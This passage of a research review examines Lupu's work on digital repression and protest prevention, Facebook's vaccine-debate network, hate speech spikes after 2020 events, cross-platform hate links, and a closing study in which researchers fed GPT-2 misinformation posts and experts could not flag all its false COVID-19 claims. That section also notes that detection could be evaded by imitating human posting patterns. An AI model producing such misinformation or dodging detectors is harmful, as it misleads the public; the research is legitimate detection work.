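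The single number *t* causes a similar difficulty because it has no unit, so nobody can say whether Egypt or China has passed the turning point. It also places very different tools on one scale. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper on China for an August 2026 conference, argues that studies of surveillance and protest disagree partly because they combine technologies that work differently. Visible cameras make people restrain themselves, while facial recognition lets the authorities find organizers before a protest grows. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* notes that police in Moscow reportedly use facial recognition to arrest people who might be on their way to protests. In Dragu and Lupu's terms, self-restraint lowers *p* and early arrests raise *S*(*r*), and a technology could do one of these well and the other badly.

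Dragu and Lupu suggest that their results could explain why earlier studies found such different relationships between dissent and repression, since the two rise together in one version of the model and move in opposite directions in another. This is possible, but a researcher testing it would have to decide which version fits a country before looking at the data, or almost any result would count as support.

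The model may also be wrong about how people react. It assumes the opposition cares only about winning and its costs, so more repression always discourages it. *Repression Works (Just Not in Moderation)* presents evidence from Chechnya and 71 countries that repression increases opposition activity at low and moderate levels and reduces it only at the extreme. That research is about government violence. Secret surveillance may cause less anger than shootings, if only because fewer people notice it, but mass censorship is hard to miss. If censorship angers people, the early stages of digital repression would be riskier for governments than Dragu and Lupu's model implies.

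Opponents can also change how they protest. *When Visibility Becomes a Liability* (2026), from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), describes governments using surveillance to make visible protest riskier for individuals, and a move towards "self-shielded" forms of protest. The model has only one kind of dissent, so it can represent a fall in protest but not a switch to other forms.

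Prevention may also be harder for governments than Dragu and Lupu assume. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* argues that a regime using AI to predict threats must choose between a strict system that flags many harmless people and a lenient one that misses real opponents. Better engineering does not remove the problem, because real threats are rare, citizens adapt, and officials have reasons to manipulate the numbers. However, a government that doesn't mind detaining harmless people can tolerate many false alarms.

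Slantchev and Matush (2019), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, offer a rival model in which rulers sometimes choose not to prevent protest. Rulers who can fully repress political action do so, but those with moderate capacity might allow open contestation. If this model is right, technology could have little effect on repression for years and then a sudden large one, once it gives a ruler full control. In Dragu and Lupu's example, by contrast, repression rises smoothly.

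### Has violence fallen because protest has?

Dragu and Lupu's most important suggestion for human rights research concerns the decline of violent abuse. They cite the political scientist Christopher Fariss, who argued in 2014 that respect for physical integrity rights had improved over time. Many scores had shown little improvement, which Fariss attributed to a changing standard of accountability. If monitors now record as torture a beating that they would have ignored in 1980, a country's score can stay the same while its police become less brutal. Other scholars dispute the improvement, and Fariss defended his claim in 2019. The disagreement is largely about how much the monitors' standards have changed.

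If violence has fallen, the usual explanations are that norms against it have spread or that legal bans have worked. Dragu and Lupu add that governments may have become better at preventing mass protests, during which the worst violence tends to happen. They point out that China has had no recent massacre of protesters on the scale of Tiananmen Square, perhaps because nobody can now organize a protest on that scale. In *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), an MIT economist similarly predicts that autocracies may come to look less violent because technology deters unrest.

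Kenya shows that violence can follow when prevention fails. Young Kenyans organized large protests in 2024 and 2025 through phones, hashtags and livestreams. These tools also gave the state what African Arguments' *AI and the New Machinery of African Repression* calls a "map of mobilisation". The protests went ahead anyway, and Amnesty International linked the crackdown to at least 128 deaths and more than 3,000 arrests. The order of events fits Dragu and Lupu's claim that the worst violence follows mobilization, although Kenya is not the kind of closed autocracy they had in mind.

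The figures may also fall because regimes hide abuse. In *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, Titova, Canen and colleagues (2025) show that observed repression may be negatively correlated with total repression, because regimes routinely conceal what they do. A country could therefore appear to improve while getting worse. Dragu and Lupu suggest that violent abuse has declined partly because people have lost freedom and privacy, which assumes that the decline is real. If Titova and colleagues are right, some of the killings may be missing from the data.

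Researchers could partly separate these explanations by looking at how governments treat the large protests that still occur. If norms or laws caused the decline, police should have become gentler towards protesters. If prevention caused it, large protests should be rarer but about as dangerous as before. Any decline that came before cheap digital surveillance would need a different explanation. Andirin, Neggers and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of Repression*, have begun to measure preventive and after-the-fact repression of protest separately, using a new database of security alerts that includes advance warnings of protests. In their model, preventive repression makes protests less predictable, so protests without warning may be a sign of repression that nobody saw.

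## Observing hate and vaccine opposition on social media

Cheap digital communication helps any group organize, whether or not it opposes a dictator. Lupu has studied two such groups, vaccine opponents and communities that post hate speech, with the physicist Neil Johnson's team. He led one of the studies and was a co-author, listed fourth or later, on the others.

### Three camps on Facebook

The earliest paper, *The online competition between pro- and anti-vaccination views* (*Nature*, May 2020), maps more than 1,300 Facebook pages that took part in arguments about vaccines. It is by Johnson, Velásquez and colleagues, with Lupu listed last.

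Each point on the map is a page together with its followers. A link runs from page A to page B if A's administrators follow or "like" B, so B's posts tend to appear in A's feed. The researchers began with pages they found by searching Facebook, then followed links from those pages to add new ones. They read the pages and sorted them into three camps. *Long-term resilience of online battle over vaccines and beyond* (Illari, Restrepo and Johnson, 2025) gives the sorting rules for an extended version of the method. A page counts as for or against vaccines if at least two of its latest 25 posts address the vaccine debate, or if its title or description states a position. The people sorting the pages disagreed about roughly 15% of them and talked until they agreed.

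Lenti and Ruffo (2022), in *Ensemble of Opinion Dynamics Models to Understand the Role of the Undecided*, give the size of each camp in the original data:

| Camp | Pages | Followers | Followers per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-vaccine | 124 | 6.9 million | 55,100 |
| Undecided | 885 | 74.1 million | 83,900 |
| Anti-vaccine | 317 | 4.2 million | 13,100 |

The anti-vaccine side had the fewest followers but more than twice as many pages as the pro-vaccine side. Its small pages were mixed in with the undecided ones, while most pro-vaccine pages were at the edge of the map, linked to one another. If, for example, a page for parents at one school links to three small anti-vaccine pages and no pro-vaccine ones, the parents will regularly see arguments against vaccines, however many people follow a large pro-vaccine page elsewhere.

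Lupu also co-wrote *Mainstreaming of conspiracy theories and misinformation* (Johnson, Velásquez and colleagues, 2021), which describes a similar route to ordinary parents. During the pandemic, conspiracy theories about fluoride and 5G reached mainstream parenting communities through alternative health communities, which made the theories more palatable.

Anti-vaccine pages gained more links than pro-vaccine pages during the measles outbreaks of 2019. Johnson and colleagues built a mathematical model that reproduced the recent growth in anti-vaccine views and predicted that these views would dominate by about 2030. Scientific American's *Anti-Vaccine Movement Could Prolong Coronavirus Pandemic, Researchers Warn* described this as an extrapolation of current trends. In the same article, Bruce Gellin of the Sabin Vaccine Institute said that researchers also need to understand what makes people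 listen to anti-vaccine content and share it. The map records links between pages, so it doesn't show why people do either.

### How the forecast has held up

Lenti and Ruffo tested the advantage of position by simulating the contest on the same map. They made both sides equally persuasive and ran three models 720 times each, with different assumptions about how undecided pages come to take a side.

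In the first model, pages copy their neighbours, and the pro-vaccine side won only 31% of the runs. In the second, undecided pages agree with both sides until their neighbours become one-sided, and the anti-vaccine side won 84%. In the third, pages also lose interest at random and become undecided again. The pro-vaccine side had more followers at the end of 75% of these runs, because an early lead among undecided pages matters less if they keep losing interest. The anti-vaccine side gained from its position in all three models, but whether it won depended on how long pages stayed persuaded. Lenti and Ruffo say their models are not meant to predict real behaviour.

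Attention on Facebook soon shifted in the opposite direction from the forecast. Kim and Kim (2021), in *The Information Ecosystem of Online Groups with Anti- and Pro-vaccine Views*, followed 2,328 pages and groups from 2012 to November 2020. Anti-vaccine groups wrote 74% of the posts in an average month, but their share fell steadily over the period. Users shared anti-vaccine groups' posts more than pro-vaccine groups' posts until February 2020, after which they shared pro-vaccine groups' posts more. Kim and Kim had no data on content that Facebook had removed, so their figures probably understate how common anti-vaccine posts once were.

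Illari and colleagues then compared the network in November 2019 and June 2025. Facebook had stepped up action against vaccine misinformation around November 2020. By 2025, 168 of 501 anti-vaccine pages were gone, compared with 37 of 211 pro-vaccine pages, and the anti-vaccine pages had lost more than half of their links. Yet the surviving anti-vaccine pages were still mixed in with the undecided ones, and the pro-vaccine pages were still at the edge. Illari and colleagues judge this largely from pictures of the network, a fairly loose test.

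Their figures imply that the anti-vaccine share of pages fell slightly, from 37% to 34%, rather than rising towards dominance. But the figures show only which pages disappeared, not whether any undecided pages came to oppose vaccines. Facebook's removals also interrupted the trend that the forecast had extrapolated.

The camp counts also differ between studies. The 2025 study's map for November 2019 has 501 anti-vaccine pages, while the original had 317, even though Illari and colleagues call the two diagrams essentially identical. The 2025 map has 241 fewer undecided pages, so many of them seem to have been counted in the other two camps instead. If the boundary is that blurred, when one camp overtakes another depends partly on where researchers draw it.

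The forecast has a few years left, but it looks doubtful. The finding about position has held up better. Confidence in vaccines also fell outside Facebook. Illari and colleagues cite a survey in which the perceived importance of childhood vaccines declined in 52 of 55 countries during the pandemic. Neither the map nor the survey can show that Facebook pages caused the decline.

Both follow-up studies give reason to doubt that deleting pages works. In two of the three models in Lenti and Ruffo's simulations, the anti-vaccine side still won after half of its pages were removed. Adding 16% more links, all to pro-vaccine pages, was enough to win over at least three quarters of the undecided.

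### Offline events and online hate

Lupu led the 2023 study *Offline events and online hate*. His team searched six platforms by hand and found 1,150 hate communities, which they defined as online groups with hate speech in at least 2 of their 20 most recent posts. Facebook, Instagram and VKontakte (a Russian network) actively moderate what people post, while Gab, Telegram and 4Chan moderate much less. The team collected the communities' public posts from June 2019 to December 2020 and kept the 59 million in English.

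Four trained annotators labelled 31,323 posts, marking hate speech on seven subjects: race, gender, religion, immigration, Jews, gender identity or sexual orientation, and ethnicity or nationalism. They had to separate hate from mere discussion of a subject. The team trained the software on 26,354 of these posts and tested it on the other 4,969. They compared eight designs and chose one that uses BERT, a language model that turns text into numbers reflecting each word's context. A separate classifier for each type of hate marked every post as containing that type or not, so one post could contain several types.

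The team next looked for the largest jumps in each type of hate speech and read 500 random hate posts from around each jump to see what had set it off. They settled on four trigger events, all in 2020:

| Trigger event | Main increases in hate speech |
|---|---|
| US killing of the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani, January | Religion 90%, antisemitism 65% |
| Refugee crisis at the Turkish-Greek border, late February | Immigration, with little change in other types |
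| Police murder of George Floyd, May | Race 250%, gender identity or sexual orientation 75%, ethnicity or nationalism 60%, gender 50%, antisemitism 40% |
| US elections, November | Gender identity or sexual orientation over 100%, immigration 50%, then gender |

A 250% rise means three and a half times the earlier level. At the end of the year, racial hate speech was still about twice as common as before Floyd's death. The baseline is the week before each event, except for the election, where it is a month earlier because people knew the election was coming.

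The first two events led to hate that was fairly clearly connected to the news. After Soleimani's death, for example, the antisemitic posts speculated that Israel was behind the killing. Floyd's murder and the election set off much broader waves of hate. Oddly, a protest about police racism was followed by more hatred of gay people, which is the study's most interesting result.

How people use slurs may be part of the explanation. When Lupu and colleagues read the election posts, they found users using anti-LGBTQ slurs against candidates, parties and voters of all kinds. Such posts are hateful, but they don't show that users had turned their attention to gay or transgender people. The same could be true of some posts after Floyd's murder, though the article does not establish this.

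The share of posts containing hate speech also rose in the early days of the protests but fell around the election. In November, the communities posted more hate speech, but their other posts increased faster. Over the 19 months, the share fell from roughly a third to a quarter, as daily hate posts rose from about 20,000 to 25,000 and all daily posts rose from about 60,000 to 100,000.

George Washington University's *Major Events Like Presidential Elections Bring Online Hate Communities Closer Together* describes a later study of the same election by Johnson's group. The study found a clear increase in hate about immigration, ethnicity and Jews around 7 November, when Joe Biden was declared the winner. Hate about immigration stood out in both studies, but the other types that stood out differed, so the election's effect on particular types of hate is less certain than it appears from the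 percentages.

### What the hate study can establish

The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 91.7% to 98.3%, but accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well they detected hate. They labelled nearly 7 million of the 59 million posts, or about 12%, as racist. A program that answered "no" every time would agree with about 88% of those labels while finding no racist posts, and it would agree even more often for the rarer types of hate. This comparison is only a rough guide, since the test posts may have had a different mix.

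Precision and recall are more useful measures than accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are racist, and recall is the share of racist posts that the classifier flags. Suppose 120 of 1,000 posts are racist and a classifier makes 80 mistakes, so its accuracy is 92%. If it misses 20 racist posts and wrongly flags 60 others, its precision is 63% and its recall is 83%. If it misses 80 and wrongly flags none, its precision is 100% but its recall is only 33%. Lupu and colleagues report accuracy in the main article and give the detailed results in a supplement. They also had people check the classifiers' labels and found the labels highly reliable.

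The percentages in the table could be misleading if the classifier's error rate changed with the news. In June 2020, many more people than usual were discussing race, and if the classifier mistook some of that discussion for racism, it would exaggerate the increase in racist posts. A constant error rate would have little effect on the percentages. For example, a classifier that always found half of the racist posts would still measure a 250% rise correctly.

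The lack of a comparison group is a more serious weakness. Lupu and colleagues followed only hate communities, so they cannot tell how much of each rise also occurred elsewhere on the internet. They acknowledge that their analysis does not show that the events caused the changes. The timing and content of the posts strongly suggest that Floyd's murder contributed to the rise in racial hate, but the evidence is weaker for the other types of hate.

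The team also found the jumps first and looked for events afterwards. This works well for explaining large jumps but poorly for estimating how often events lead to them, because it misses events that no jump followed. The article does mention one such event, the police killing of Breonna Taylor in March 2020, which drew little reaction in these communities. Lupu and colleagues suggest that media attention explains some of the difference, since the national media hardly covered Taylor's death at first, but they leave that for others to test.

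Most of the data come from 4Chan, so the overall results largely reflect that platform. On Facebook, daily posts containing racial hate rose tenfold within days of Floyd's death and were still at five times their earlier level a month later. This was the largest percentage increase on any platform, though 4Chan added the most posts. Gab and Telegram also saw very large increases, while VKontakte changed little and Instagram had too few hate posts to analyse. The study leaves out images, video and audio, so it misses hateful memes.

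In George Washington University's *GW Study Links Offline Events to Spikes in Online Hate Speech* (2023), Lupu said that Floyd's murder and the protests "triggered sharp increases in online hate speech", a causal claim that the research article avoids. He added that hate in these communities had still not returned to its earlier level. The study's data end in 2020, but the team was still monitoring about 2,000 communities. Lupu said the results show that content moderation is important and hard to do well. He advised moderators on mainstream platforms to watch what people are saying on fringe ones.

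### Links between platforms

That advice fits an earlier study, *Online hate network spreads malicious COVID-19 content* (Velásquez, Leahy and colleagues, 2021). Lupu was the fourth of its nine authors. The study mapped links from 1,245 hate communities on the same six platforms between June 2019 and March 2020. Facebook blocks links to 4Chan, but a Facebook user can link to a VKontakte group that links to 4Chan. Material that one platform has deleted can return through similar indirect links.

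Velásquez and colleagues propose making these routes longer, so that moderators have more chances to catch the material. If moderators caught 20% of it at each step, 64% would remain after two steps but only 33% after five. Platforms could lengthen the routes without cooperation from 4Chan or Telegram. However, the proposal comes from a mathematical model, and a link shows only that people could have followed it. Only 341 of the hate communities, or 27%, belonged to the main connected network.

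Later work by Johnson's group supports monitoring fringe platforms. The GW Hatchet, the university's student newspaper, reported in 2025 that the group had traced hate speech from smaller platforms such as 4Chan and Telegram to larger ones, which Johnson called "passive receivers". This finding goes further than Lupu's 2023 study, which found hate rising on both kinds of platform but did not establish where it started. A newer model by the group, described in George Washington University's *GW Study Shows Why Online Hate Crackdowns Can Backfire*, suggests that removing extremist communities may slow the spread of hate at first but later let it spread again.

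### Misinformation from a language model

Lupu has also co-written one study of what AI can do, *Machine Learning Language Models*, as the fourth of five authors. Sear, Leahy and colleagues fed GPT-2, an early text-generating model from OpenAI, posts from social media communities known for health misinformation. The model produced new false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines. The researchers showed these to the experts who had classified the original posts, without telling them that a machine had written the text. None of the experts identified all of the machine-written passages.

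That is an easy standard for the machine to meet, since an expert who spotted 99 out of 100 would still have failed. Sear and colleagues concluded that anyone could use software like GPT-2 to produce unlimited misinformation. But their warning has held up, because GPT-2 was the best GPT model that anyone could freely download at the time, and current models write far better. They proposed a statistical method for detecting differences between the dynamics of the machine's output and typical human behaviour. This could still help when single posts look human, unless whoever runs the model learns to imitate those patterns too.
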